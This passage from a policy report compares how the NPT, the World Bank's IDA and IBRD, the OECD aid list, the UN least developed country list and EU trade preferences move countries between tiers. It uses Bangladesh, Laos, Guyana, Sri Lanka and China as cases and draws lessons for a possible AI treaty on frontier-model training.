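Bringing India or Pakistan into the upper tier would also add less than it seems, because the duties there are light and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have been keeping them that way. The NPT review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to an American demand for a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. They also report that the five states, despite quarrelling about each other's arsenals, worked together to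 strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The first draft had included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists this among the language that negotiators removed or weakened.

They also dropped the paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The conference therefore couldn't agree even to mention the one state that had joined the lower tier and then crossed the threshold. Iran complained that the United States and Israel had attacked facilities under safeguards, though the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Even so, a government that compares Iran's treatment with North Korea's might decide that nuclear weapons bring safety whether or not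 a treaty recognises them. Keeping the tier closed can deny such a government status and trade, but not the safety it wants most.

### A privilege in one treaty, a burden in another

In the ozone, trade and climate regimes, the upper tier is mostly a burden, so countries in the lighter tier usually try to stay there. The NPT's upper tier is a privilege because its members may keep nuclear weapons and need not accept inspections. India has therefore spent years seeking a status closer to theirs, while other states have resisted.

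A cut-off date keeps latecomers out of the upper tier, which denies them a privilege if that tier carries extra rights but would exempt them from a burden if it carries heavier obligations. If an AI treaty required inspections only in states that had trained a frontier model before 2027, a state that trained its first one in 2028 would never have to admit an inspector.

An AI treaty would resemble the NPT if it let today's leading states keep training frontier models and forbade all others to do so. A future cut-off date would then encourage states just below the threshold to cross it in time. If the upper tier only added inspections and reporting, a state near the threshold would instead have reason to stay below it or hide its progress. Negotiators might well combine the two approaches by letting a state train powerful models only if it accepts inspections. They would then have to decide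 what happens when a state crosses the threshold without permission. Refusing to recognise that state would deny it the right to train such models, but would also leave the newest frontier developer uninspected unless the inspection duty applied anyway.

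## How do the World Bank and aid donors decide that a country no longer qualifies?

The World Bank is slow to graduate countries, even though it can stop lending to a country without its consent, which should make graduation easier than it is under the treaty regimes. IDA, the Bank's fund for poor countries, uses its income threshold mainly to start a review, and some countries have stayed in the fund for decades after crossing it. The Bank has reason to be cautious, because 13 of the 46 countries that graduated from IDA later had to return.

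### Two tests for cheap loans

IDA's founding articles reserve its money for less developed areas. They also forbid it to lend where a country could borrow on reasonable terms from private sources or from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the part of the World Bank that lends at close to market rates. To qualify, a country must therefore have a GNI per capita below a cut-off that IDA updates every year, and must not be creditworthy enough for IBRD loans. The cut-off was $1,325 for fiscal 2026 and rose to $1,365 on 1 July 2026, according to *A Better Outcome for the Poorest* (Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez, 2026), a paper from the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

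IDA's budget has shaped the cut-off more than any theory of need. According to IDA (2001), the original ceiling was $250 per person in 1964 and rose with inflation. By the early 1980s IDA couldn't afford to lend to every country below the ceiling, so it stopped lending to those near the top. The resulting lower line became the official cut-off, which was $885 in 2000, when the original ceiling had reached $1,445.

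IDA adjusts the cut-off for inflation but not for growth, so it fell from 17.4% of the world's average income per person in fiscal 1989 to 10.3% in fiscal 2024, according to the World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023). If it had kept pace with average income, it would have been $2,225 instead of $1,315. A fixed compute threshold in an AI treaty would also fall relative to the compute used by the most advanced systems, so it would cover more and more states.

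To judge creditworthiness, IBRD assesses whether a government is likely to be able and willing to repay it over the life of its loans. According to IBRD (2022), whose description of the method dates from 2012, credit analysts usually visit the country to consult the finance ministry, central bank, other lenders and academics. They then write a note of 15 to 30 pages on eight subjects, including political risk, governance, foreign debt, public finances and growth prospects. The subjects have no fixed weights, so extreme political risk can outweigh good results on everything else. A committee of analysts debates the note and compares the country with IBRD's existing high-risk borrowers. The country should normally be at least as creditworthy as they are.

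The IBRD doesn't show the report to the country's government or to the Bank's board. A lender can reasonably keep its opinion of a borrower's politics private, but few governments would accept heavier treaty duties based on an assessment they couldn't read.

### From the cut-off to graduation

A country that crosses the cut-off usually passes through one or two intermediate stages before it graduates, and its loans become more expensive as it does. Mathiasen and colleagues list the terms below for April 2026. The grant element is the share of a loan that amounts to a gift, compared with borrowing at 5%.

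| Stage | How a country gets there | Typical new loan | Grant element |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA-only | Income below the cut-off, not creditworthy for IBRD | 31 years at 1.28%; grants for some countries with risky debts | 43%; 100% for grants |
| Gap | Income above the cut-off for more than two years, still not creditworthy | 25 years at 2.11% | 30% |
| Blend | Creditworthy for some IBRD lending | The same IDA terms, plus some IBRD loans | 30% on the IDA part |
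| IBRD-only | Graduation from IDA | Up to 20 years at a floating rate | 3.5% to 6% |

A country moves to gap status almost automatically, but its move to blend status depends on its government, because IBRD assesses a country's creditworthiness only when the government asks. A good result gives the government access to IBRD loans but also brings graduation closer, so a government content with IDA's terms has little reason to ask. Honduras was last below the current cut-off in 2005 and is still a gap country.

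In the final step, Bank staff assess the country's prospects, and representatives of IDA's donors and other members decide whether it can manage without IDA. There is no timetable, but earlier graduates spent about two of IDA's three-year funding rounds as blend countries. Graduation normally takes effect at the end of a round.

Graduation can also make old loans more expensive. IDA's loan agreements let it double a country's repayments of principal once the country has been above the cut-off for three consecutive years and is creditworthy for IBRD. Some blend countries seem to meet these conditions, but IDA has used the clause only on graduates. Staying in the blend category therefore lets a country keep the original repayment terms on its old loans as well as its access to new ones.

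Graduation can be slow even when a country has clearly become rich. Oil made Guyana the first high-income country in IDA in fiscal 2024, and its income per person is now about 15 times the cut-off. The World Bank proposed considering Guyana for graduation only after its government had requested a creditworthiness assessment, and the proposal was to do so at the end of the funding round that runs to June 2028.

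### Why graduates came back

The World Bank's *IDA Graduates* page counted 46 graduations and nine returns to IDA by July 2020. The nine exclude Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines, which returned and then graduated again. Including those three and Sri Lanka, which returned in 2022, 13 countries have returned, or 28% of all graduates. There were still 46 graduates in November 2023, and the Bank recommended no country for graduation at the end of the funding round that closed in June 2025.

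Most returns to IDA happened between 1989 and 1994, and nearly all the countries involved had left in the 1970s or early 1980s. The World Bank blames lower oil prices in Nigeria, a devaluation in Honduras, recession in Côte d'Ivoire and economic mismanagement in Zimbabwe. These countries had become poor again by IDA's standard. Nigeria's income was $370 per person when it returned, below the $580 cut-off. Five of the countries that returned in those years later received large-scale debt relief.

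By 2001, IDA was describing eligibility as a "two-way street", since countries that had graduated could become eligible again, but it saw this as risky. It also worried that cheap loans would look like a reward for bad economic management. A country that had lost its creditworthiness through poor government therefore had to govern to a decent standard for some time before it could borrow from IDA again, although IDA could make exceptions for governments committed to reform.

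Sri Lanka's return to IDA was unusual because the country was still fairly well off. It had become a blend country in fiscal 2012 and graduated in fiscal 2017, after roughly the usual interval. Its growth was already slowing in 2019. The pandemic then sharply reduced two of its main sources of foreign currency, tourism and money sent home by Sri Lankans abroad, and the government's policy mistakes made matters worse. The country ran short of reserves to pay for essential imports and service its foreign debt. The government defaulted on its international bonds and asked creditors to restructure its debts, and the Bank concluded that Sri Lanka was no longer creditworthy for any IBRD lending. IDA's members endorsed the country's return on 2 November 2022, effective 5 December. IDA also cancelled the accelerated repayments that had followed graduation.

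Sri Lanka failed the income test because its income per person was $3,820, about three times the cut-off. The Bank readmitted it anyway, reasoning that other countries were leaving IDA at incomes well above the cut-off. A year later the Bank proposed a general guide for such cases that would compare a country's income with the average for gap and blend countries, excluding small states. That average was $2,226, so Sri Lanka would probably have failed this test too. Under the proposal, the Bank could still consider other factors, such as poverty, exposure to shocks and commitment to reform.

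Viet Nam graduated in the same year as Sri Lanka and has not returned, although Sri Lanka was richer at the time. The Bank could not have told from income alone which country was at risk.

For shorter crises, the Bank can offer IDA money to a graduate without moving the country back to the lighter tier. It did this for Moldova and Mongolia, which graduated in mid-2020 as the pandemic spread. This temporary help ends automatically and avoids a second argument about the country's status.

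### What changed after the 1990s

Because some countries that had graduated qualified again in the 1990s, the World Bank began to consider more than income and creditworthiness before graduating a country. *Moving Up the Ladder*, a World Bank working paper by Dobronogov, Knack and Wilson (2020), lists the added factors as a country's economic prospects, risk of debt distress, vulnerability to shocks, institutional weakness, and levels of poverty and social development.

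The three researchers studied what had actually influenced the decisions, using data on IDA-eligible countries from 1987 to 2016 and graduation decisions for fiscal 1989 to 2018. They fitted a pooled logit model, which treats each country in each year as one observation and estimates how the probability of being a graduate varies with the country's characteristics. They added a term for the years before fiscal 1999 so that the effects could differ between those years and later ones.

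| Period | What made a country more likely to be a graduate |
|---|---|
| Throughout | Higher income per person, creditworthiness, larger size |
| From fiscal 1999 | Also longer life expectancy, less poverty, more urbanisation, stronger institutions |

These results fit the Bank's account of a broader judgment, but they are weak evidence about how it decided before 1999. The Bank lists only the Philippines and St Kitts as graduating between fiscal 1989 and 1998, so the early results probably reflect which of the older graduates avoided falling back. The later period had more graduations, about 17, but still too few to separate the effects of life expectancy, urbanisation and good institutions easily, because the three tend to go together.

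The Bank now uses a similar statistical model to forecast graduations, but graduation forecasts have a poor record. In 2011, the Center for Global Development's *What Should Happen to IDA after It Loses Most of Its Clients?* projected that IDA would lose more than half of its eligible countries within 10 to 15 years. Fifteen years later, IDA has 78 eligible countries, the same number as in January 2001.

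### Should graduation follow fixed rules?

The same think tank now argues that the Bank has become too lenient. Mathiasen and colleagues found that 47 of the 78 eligible countries were above the fiscal 2026 cut-off. Between fiscal 2020 and 2025, gap and blend countries received 42% of IDA's resources on average, while the poorer IDA-only countries received 54%. As donors cut their aid budgets, giving money to better-off countries increasingly means giving less to poorer ones.

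The figure of 47 overstates the problem somewhat. It includes 23 small economies, mostly islands, which can borrow under an exception that IDA created in 1985 because such countries are highly exposed to economic shocks. IDA has since extended the exception to small states on the mainland. But eight of these economies now have incomes above $7,855, the level at which even IBRD starts to discuss graduation, so the exception is harder to defend for them.

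The criticism is stronger for larger countries. Kosovo's income has never been below the cut-off and is more than five times that level. Pakistan was already a blend country before 2000, and in its plan for the country, the Bank doesn't expect it to graduate before 2035. Mathiasen and colleagues trace such cases to an inconsistency in the policy. IDA uses two tests to admit a country but weighs around ten considerations before graduating it, so a country that no longer meets either test can usually find some reason to stay.

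They propose replacing the borrower's request with set criteria for moving from gap to blend status, and writing a path to graduation into the Bank's plan for every blend country. At present only Pakistan's plan mentions graduation. IBRD would also give more weight to repayment records and to whether a country can sell bonds abroad. Benin has issued five international bonds since 2020, yet IBRD does not consider it creditworthy. To show how a rule might work, the paper scores countries on three criteria:

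- income at least double the cut-off over two funding rounds
- a low or moderate risk of debt distress
- market access, as the International Monetary Fund defines it

Kosovo and Uzbekistan meet all three and would graduate, as would Guyana because of its high income. Another 13 countries that meet two, including Bangladesh and Fiji, would move to IBRD but get part of their money on softer terms, such as a 20-year loan at 3%. The softer loans would address the sudden loss of cheap finance, which the Center for Global Development's *Priming the Pump for a Successful IDA22* calls a perennial complaint of graduates.

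The Bank is cautious partly because the cut-off has fallen so far behind world incomes that a country can cross it while still very poor. Many of the countries above it also have dangerous debts. Of the ten blend countries for which the Bank had comparable debt assessments in June 2023, seven were in debt distress or at high risk of it, and only Uzbekistan was at low risk. IBRD also has reason to avoid risky loans, because it needs a top credit rating to borrow cheaply and doesn't charge riskier countries more or write off loans. Of the 40 countries that qualified for the main debt-relief schemes, 23 had once been able to borrow from IBRD.

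Mathiasen and colleagues reply that governments rarely default on development banks. The average default rate over 40 years was 0.77%, and the banks recovered all overdue principal and interest in the cases that have ended. This shows that IBRD could safely take on more borrowers, but not that those countries would be financially secure, because governments in trouble usually repay development banks before other creditors. IBRD can be paid in full while a country's economy collapses. Bond sales are also doubtful evidence of strength, since Sri Lanka sold bonds and then defaulted on them. Mathiasen and colleagues call bond sales a crude proxy, and they concede that moving the better borrowers would weaken the credit quality of both lenders. IDA would also eventually lose repayments, about a third of which come from blend countries.

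The Bank's decision depends partly on whether it would rather risk graduating a country too early or too late. Early graduation is easy to recognize as a mistake, because the country has to return for aid. When a country graduates too late, poorer countries go without clinics and roads that the money could have built, which are hard to count. Officials who decide case by case will therefore tend to wait. In an AI treaty, waiting would be the more dangerous mistake, because a state could be training frontier models under rules meant for states that can't.

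Donors can take up the proposal when they negotiate IDA's next funding round, which should begin in early 2027.

### The OECD's simpler rule

Graduation from the aid list kept by the OECD's donor committee is much closer to automatic. The list determines which countries a donor can give aid to and have it count as official development assistance, the figure governments use to measure their generosity. Every three years the committee reviews the list and drops countries that have been above the World Bank's high-income line for three consecutive years. It doesn't first have to decide whether a country's debts are manageable or its institutions are strong.

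A simple rule is easier to accept here because the threshold is high and the consequences are milder. The high-income line is about ten times IDA's cut-off, so countries have usually left IDA long before they reach it. Donors may keep helping a country that leaves the list, but they can no longer count the money as aid.

The rule is still slow. A country needs three years above the line, and if it has only two at a review, it stays eligible until the next one. A country that first crossed the line in 2021 would have had to wait for the 2026 review, five years later.

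Guyana meets the test at that review because it has been above the line every year since 2022. The OECD rule would therefore take Guyana off the aid list while IDA, which many of the same governments fund, still counts it as eligible for cheap loans. Both bodies use the same World Bank income figures, but the OECD committee treats high income as sufficient, while IDA also waits for Guyana to request a credit assessment.

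### China and ordinary World Bank loans

China received its last IDA credit in fiscal 1999 but went on borrowing from IBRD, which has a separate graduation policy. Crossing IBRD's income threshold again only opens a discussion of graduation. *Crossing the Threshold* (Heckelman, Knack and Rogers, 2011) traces the idea to 1973 and the present policy to 1982. Under that policy, a country should graduate once it can borrow from capital markets on reasonable terms and has made enough progress in building the institutions it needs for economic and social development.

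The three researchers studied countries above the threshold between 1982 and 2008 and found that practice broadly followed the policy. A country one standard deviation richer than another was about 4 percentage points more likely to have graduated, and a similar difference in the quality of institutions added about 2 points. Judging by their model, Hungary and Latvia seem to have graduated too early, and both borrowed from the Bank again after the global financial crisis. Of the 25 countries that had graduated from IBRD since 1970, six later returned or borrowed again.

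The case that China still needs IBRD loans is weak. Its income per person is far above the $7,855 threshold, it can borrow in capital markets, and it finances projects in other developing countries. Yet at the end of 2025 it was still one of IBRD's ten largest borrowers, owing about $14 billion. Continuing to borrow costs China little extra. Countries above the threshold but not yet high-income pay at most 0.2 percentage points more on the longest loans than countries below it, according to figures in Mathiasen and colleagues.

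*Kina inte längre ”utvecklingsland”* (Augustin, 2026), citing the Swedish business newspaper Dagens industri, reported in July 2026 that the World Bank will give China no new money from 2031. Annual lending to China had already fallen by about 70%, from 23 billion Swedish kronor in 2017 (somewhat over $2 billion) to 7 billion in 2025. The United States and Japan had criticised the loans. French Hill, who chairs the financial services committee of the US House of Representatives, welcomed the decision as a return to common sense.

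China will therefore have borrowed from IBRD for more than 30 years after leaving IDA, and it has about five years' notice that the loans will end. A small and shrinking loan programme was probably easier for China to give up than its later deadlines under the Montreal Protocol or its existing rights at the WTO. China also didn't have to concede anything about its status. The decision covers only the Bank's own loans, so China can go on calling itself a "developing country" everywhere else, despite Augustin's headline that it is no longer one.

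## How do countries leave the UN's least developed category?

A country leaves the UN's list of least developed countries (LDCs) after meeting set criteria at two reviews in a row, three years apart. The UN doesn't need the country's consent, whereas the climate convention lets every country veto its own graduation. But a government can ask for more time, and the General Assembly has readily granted it. In October 2026 the Assembly postponed Bangladesh's exit by three years, although Bangladesh had met all three criteria since 2018.

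The UN General Assembly created the category in 1971 for poor countries that face severe structural obstacles to development. Nine countries have left it: Botswana (1994), Cabo Verde (2007), Maldives (2011), Samoa (2014), Equatorial Guinea (2017), Vanuatu (2020), Bhutan (2023), São Tomé and Príncipe (2024) and Laos (2026). The UN's economic and social department listed 44 members in 2025 (UN DESA 2025), so Laos's exit leaves 43.

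None of the nine countries has returned to the list, whereas 13 of the 46 that graduated from IDA have gone back to it. This is partly because the UN makes it much harder to get back onto the list than to stay on it.

### Separate thresholds for joining and leaving

The Committee for Development Policy, a group of 24 experts who serve in a personal capacity, measures countries against three criteria. The first is GNI per capita, averaged over three years. The second is the human assets index, which combines six measures of health and education, such as child mortality, stunting and adult literacy. The third is the economic and environmental vulnerability index, which combines eight measures of exposure to shocks, including dependence on a few exports, unstable harvests and the share of people living on low-lying coasts. A high score is good on the human assets index but bad on the vulnerability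 index.

| Criterion | To join (2024 review) | To leave (2024 review) |
|---|---|---|
| GNI per capita | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human assets index | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | 36 or more | 32 or less |
| How many criteria a country must meet | All three | Two, or income alone at $3,918 or more |

The committee links the income thresholds to the World Bank's low-income line and updates them. By 2026, the income threshold for leaving was $1,346.

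A country can therefore leave while still poor, if its people are healthy and educated enough and its economy is stable enough. Nepal qualified this way. A country can also leave with one serious weakness. The Solomon Islands passed on income and human assets, although its vulnerability score in 2025 was 50.0, worse than the LDC average of 39.8, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy (2025). The income-only route is for countries that the committee thinks can afford to deal with their own weaknesses, provided the income looks likely to last. Equatorial Guinea left by this route after finding oil.

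The gap between the two sets of thresholds stops countries from moving on and off the list because of small changes in their figures. Nepal's income was $1,300 at the 2024 review, according to UN DESA's *Country profile* (2025), and $1,404 in the committee's figures a year later. With a single threshold at $1,306, Nepal would have crossed it within a year, and one bad harvest might have pushed it back below. With two thresholds, a country between $1,088 and $1,306 keeps its current status, whether it is on the list or off it. The drawback is that two countries with identical figures can be treated differently, depending on whether they were already on the list.

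A country that has graduated can return only if it meets all three criteria for joining at once, which probably makes returning harder than the gap between the joining and graduation thresholds does. Bangladesh's income was $2,684 at the 2024 review. To meet the joining criteria, its income would have had to fall by almost 60%, and its health, education and vulnerability scores would have had to be much worse. Even then, the committee could have turned Bangladesh down if the decline looked temporary, as it did with Cameroon in 1997 and Congo in 2000 and 2006.

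Joining the category also requires the government's agreement. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) records that Ghana objected to joining in 1994, Papua New Guinea at two reviews and Zimbabwe at five. Some governments presumably dislike the label more than they want the benefits. The fact that no graduate has rejoined therefore doesn't prove that none got into trouble.

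The UN has also delayed at least one country's exit. Angola was due to leave because of its oil income, but the General Assembly gave it three more years after oil prices fell. By 2025 Angola was no longer among the countries due to leave. If it had left on the original date, it might have left too early, as some countries did with IDA, and later returned to the category.

### From the first review to the exit date

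The standard procedure takes about six years:

1. At one of its three-yearly reviews, the committee finds that a country meets the criteria for leaving. UN agencies then study the country's weaknesses and what it would lose by graduating.
2. Three years later, the committee checks the figures again and hears the government's views. If the country still qualifies, the committee can recommend graduation or wait until the next review.
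3. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN body of 54 governments, considers the recommendation, usually in June or July.
4. The General Assembly takes note of the recommendation and sets an exit date. The country normally gets three years to prepare, or up to five if the committee thinks it needs them.
5. The country comes off the list on that date without having to do anything.

A country that fails the second check has to start again, so the interval between reviews serves as a confirmation period. The committee also looks at supplementary indicators, which have no thresholds, to catch problems that the three criteria miss. Meeting the criteria twice therefore makes a country eligible but doesn't guarantee a recommendation.

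A committee of experts recommends graduation, but governments decide. ECOSOC has postponed cases when its members couldn't reach consensus. In 2024 the committee recommended Cambodia, Senegal and Djibouti. A year later Cambodia and Senegal had exit dates in 2029, but Djibouti had none. Tuvalu, first recommended in 2012, was also still waiting. A reluctant government can't veto the decision, but it can make its case to the committee, ECOSOC and finally the Assembly.

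The Assembly can also extend the preparatory period after a disaster or a severe economic shock. Before 2026 it had done so five times, each time for three years. The Maldives got an extension after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which struck days after the Assembly had approved the country's graduation. Samoa got one after a tsunami in 2009, and Vanuatu after a cyclone in 2015. Angola and the Solomon Islands later received extensions too. In the first three cases, the disaster did sudden physical damage that the criteria were slow to reflect, which is a good reason to allow extensions.

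### Which benefits end, and who decides

Leaving the list ends benefits reserved for LDCs, but the UN controls few of them. The most valuable is usually duty-free access to foreign markets, which each importing country grants under its own rules. LDCs also get extra exemptions at the WTO, such as not having to protect patents on medicines until 2033, which has helped Bangladesh build a large industry making cheap generic drugs. They can also draw on their own climate fund, pay less into the UN budget and get help with travel to UN meetings.

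Graduates don't lose all their benefits at once. The UN calls the gradual withdrawal a "smooth transition" and expects each country to write a strategy for managing its own. The General Assembly asks donors and trading partners to extend their help for a time or phase it out gradually, but it can't require them to. Some benefits have a fixed extension. The EU, for instance, keeps its duty-free scheme open to graduates for three years. For other benefits, each provider decides case by case whether to grant an extension and for how long.

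This makes it hard for a government to plan, because it may know its country's exit date five years ahead without knowing what the country will lose on that date. WTO ministers added to the uncertainty in March 2026, when they failed to agree on extending several exemptions for LDCs.

Graduation from the list doesn't end a country's access to IDA loans or ordinary development aid, because the World Bank and the OECD's donor committee apply their own rules. In 2024 the World Bank classified 20 of the 45 LDCs as lower-middle-income and one as upper-middle-income.

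Forecasts of graduation's cost to Bangladesh vary widely. *Strategy towards Bangladesh’s Sustainable LDC Graduation* (2018), by the Dhaka think tank Centre for Policy Dialogue, estimated that exporters would face additional tariffs of about 6.7% and lose $2.7 billion in sales, roughly 7% of the country's exports at the time. A more recent UNCTAD model, cited in LightCastle Partners' *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026), projects that exports would fall 28% if Bangladesh moves to the EU's standard scheme for developing countries, and 32% if it loses all preferences. There is some evidence against the higher figures from the United States, which gives Bangladeshi clothing no preference. Bangladesh has remained a leading supplier there even as American tariffs rose from 15% to 25%. But its competitors faced new American tariffs too, whereas losing EU preferences would put only Bangladesh at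 a disadvantage.

Estimates for Nepal differ just as widely. The United Nations' *Nepal graduation status* page reports a forecast by the International Trade Centre, a trade agency of the UN and the WTO, that tariff changes could reduce Nepal's exports by 4.3%. Nepali officials warned that employment in productive sectors could be affected by up to 35%. It is hard to see how such a small fall in exports could put so many jobs at risk.

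The committee monitors countries for seven to nine years after they graduate, but a smooth exit for Samoa or Bhutan is a poor guide to what will happen to millions of garment workers in Dhaka. Five of the nine earlier graduates are small island states, and most of the others depend on diamonds, oil or hydropower. None had a clothing industry anywhere near as large as Bangladesh's.

### How Bangladesh got three more years

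Bangladesh joined the list in 1975. When it first qualified to leave, its income was $1,274 per person, just above the $1,230 threshold. It then grew faster than the Centre for Policy Dialogue had projected, and its margin widened at each review.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | The committee finds that Bangladesh meets all three criteria |
| February 2021 | Bangladesh meets them again, and the committee recommends graduation |
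| November 2021 | The Assembly sets the exit for 24 November 2026, allowing five years to prepare instead of three because of the pandemic |
| 2024 | The committee considers the effects of recent shocks and sees no need for a further extension; an uprising brings down the government |
| 2025 | Business groups lobby for a delay; the interim government decides not to ask for one |
| 18 February 2026 | A new government asks for three more years, one day after taking office |
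| May 2026 | The committee supports an extension but prefers a shorter one |
| 21 July 2026 | ECOSOC asks the Assembly to act before the exit date |
| 29 October 2026 | The Assembly moves the exit to 24 November 2029 |

Khatun (2026), in *Deferring Bangladesh's LDC graduation and the road ahead*, writes that Bangladesh's interim government at first seemed to favour delaying graduation. The new government moved so quickly that it can't have carried out a fresh assessment before asking for a deferral. Businesses wanted more time to prepare for the loss of duty-free access and to address problems in the clothing and drug industries.

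The committee's assessment covered nine shocks, according to LightCastle Partners, a Bangladeshi consultancy. It had already weighed four of them in 2024, including the aftermath of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, when it concluded that Bangladesh didn't need more time. The other five had appeared or worsened since:

- conflict in the Middle East and the Red Sea
- the WTO's failure to extend exemptions for LDCs
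- newly reported irregularities in Bangladesh's banks
- the change of government after the 2024 uprising
- a shortage of money for 1.09 million Rohingya refugees

Bangladesh's argument about the Middle East became much stronger ten days after it made its request, when war broke out in Iran and threatened supplies of liquefied natural gas. Bangladesh buys 78% of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar. Its economy was already weak. Growth had slowed from more than 7% a year to around 4%, and borrowers had stopped repaying almost a third of all bank loans.

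But Bangladesh still met the thresholds by a wide margin. In 2026 its income was $2,921 per person, more than double the $1,346 it needed. It scored 79.4 on human assets and 23.7 on vulnerability. As LightCastle Partners reads the assessment, the committee saw the shocks as a reason to give Bangladesh more time, not to reconsider its graduation.

The committee also thought that a shorter extension would be better for lasting progress, because staying on the list would delay the benefits of graduation, according to The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026). Bangladesh's strategy was to rely less on trade preferences and move into more valuable products, but factory owners have less reason to change while they can still sell basic clothing duty-free.

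The committee made its support conditional on significant progress with reforms, especially of banks and tax collection, and said it would not support another extension. These conditions have little force because, as LightCastle Partners points out, Bangladesh's graduation in 2029 depends only on the three criteria. If it still meets them, it will leave even without any reforms. In mid-November, almost three weeks after the Assembly's decision, the commerce minister said the government was still drawing up its three-year action plan, according to Xinhua's *Bangladesh seeks World Bank support for trade reforms, export diversification* (2026).

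LightCastle Partners nevertheless considers 2029 a hard deadline, because Bangladesh will have used up the UN's goodwill. That seems optimistic, given how the last extension came about. In 2024 the committee saw no need for one, but it changed its mind two years later. The Assembly then granted the full three years although the committee had advised fewer, and it could overrule the committee again.

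Other governments did not resist either. Uruguay introduced the resolution on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026) reports that the Assembly adopted it by voice vote and that no country spoke against it. The EU, France and Canada supported the extension but urged Bangladesh to continue its reforms. Bangladesh's foreign minister chaired the meeting as the Assembly's president for that session, but this probably made no difference, since other countries would lose only a little tariff revenue for three more years and none wanted to be the one that put Bangladeshi garment workers out of a job.

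### Nepal stayed and Laos left

The same resolution postponed Nepal's exit to November 2029. Nepal had asked for a delay in May 2026, three months after Bangladesh did. IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026) lists its reasons, including conflict in West Asia, growth of only 2.3% in the last fiscal year and climate-related problems. Nepal also cited its slow progress in carrying out its transition strategy. Accepting that reason could reward governments for not preparing. The committee tried to limit this problem by tying its support to a clear plan with deadlines, according to a later version of the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status* page.

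Laos was due to leave on 24 November 2026, the same day as Bangladesh and Nepal, and it left on schedule. WTO members congratulated it six days later (WTO, 2026). Chowdhury (2026), in *United Nations Least Developed Country Category*, had expected Laos, like Bangladesh and Nepal, to get an extension, and observed that the same case for delay might apply to every country due to graduate.

The committee's 2025 scores would not have predicted this outcome:

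| | GNI per capita | Human assets | Vulnerability | First met the criteria | Exit date | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to leave | $1,306 or more | 66 or more | 32 or less | – | – | About 6 years |
| Laos | $2,375 | 75.3 | 30.6 | March 2018 | November 2026 | 8 years 8 months |
| Bangladesh | $2,899 | 77.8 | 22.1 | March 2018 | November 2029 | 11 years 8 months |
| Nepal | $1,404 | 77.6 | 29.0 | March 2015 | November 2029 | 14 years 8 months |

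Laos left the category while Bangladesh stayed, even though Bangladesh did better on all three criteria. The difference is that the Lao government wanted to leave. It made graduation a national priority in 2000, according to an article by its deputy foreign minister and the UN's representative in the country, summarised in Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026). They called graduation a national milestone and pointed to a fall in the poverty rate from 46% in 1993 to around 15%. Laos also had less to lose, since it exports mostly to neighbours such as Thailand and China and sells little clothing, the trade Bangladesh was worried about.

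In practice, once a country meets the criteria for leaving, its government has a great deal of influence over when it does. This is tolerable for the LDC list because a late exit mainly means that a country that is still fairly poor keeps some help for longer. The same provision would be riskier in an AI treaty, because a state with failing banks could ask to postpone inspections even though its banks have nothing to do with how dangerous its models are.

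The times in the table also leave out any delay before the committee finds that a country qualifies to leave. The 2024 review used average income for 2020 to 2022, so its latest income data were more than a year old. A country that starts to qualify just after a review must also wait almost three years for the next one. Bangladesh and Laos may therefore have qualified some time before the committee first found that they did in 2018.

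For Bangladesh's exporters, the main effect of leaving the list will be losing duty-free access to the EU. If the EU keeps its present rules, that will happen in late 2032, more than 14 years after the country first qualified to leave.

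## How do trade preference schemes graduate countries and products?

Bangladesh has duty-free access to the EU through a trade preference scheme. Under these schemes, usually called Generalised Schemes of Preferences (GSPs), an importer charges lower tariffs on goods from developing countries without asking them to cut their own. The importer grants and can withdraw the lower tariffs by its own law, so no country can veto its own graduation. The EU uses numerical rules to graduate countries, and can also graduate a country in one group of products at a time. Indian steel and machinery, for example, now face full EU tariffs, while Indian clothing still gets a discount.

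Trade rules normally require a country to charge all WTO members the same tariff. Governments first allowed an exception for developing countries in 1971 and made it permanent in 1979, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021). Although WTO members choose whether to call themselves developing countries in negotiations, each importer decides which countries its preference scheme treats as developing, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

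In 2004, in a case brought by India, WTO appeal judges ruled that an importing country may treat developing countries differently from one another only if their needs differ by some objective standard. This gives importing countries a reason to rely on published figures rather than case-by-case judgment.

### How countries leave the EU scheme

The EU scheme covers 65 countries in three arrangements, according to the European Commission's *Joint Report to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Standard GSP reduces or removes tariffs on about two thirds of product lines for 11 countries. GSP+ removes tariffs on the same lines for eight countries that have ratified a list of conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and governance. Everything But Arms gives duty-free access for all goods except weapons to 46 countries, made up of the LDCs and two countries that recently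 left the LDC list.

A new regulation will govern the scheme from 1 January 2027. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out when a country loses its place:

| What triggers the exit | When the preferences end |
|---|---|
| The World Bank puts the country in the upper-middle or high-income group for three consecutive years | 1 January of the second calendar year after the year in which it meets this test |
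| A trade agreement gives the country equal or better access for substantially all its trade | 1 January of the third calendar year after the year in which the agreement takes effect |
| The UN removes the country from the LDC list | Three years later, when it loses Everything But Arms but can move to standard GSP or GSP+ |

Indonesia's exit shows roughly how long the income route takes. The World Bank classed Indonesia as upper-middle income in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1951* (2025) ends its preferences on 1 January 2027. The 2023 classification used 2022 income, so Indonesia will have kept its preferences for four years after the end of the first year in which it earned enough to lose them. The old law counted a year's notice from the date the Commission's decision took effect, so a late decision could have delayed the exit.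 The new law counts from the year in which the country meets the test.

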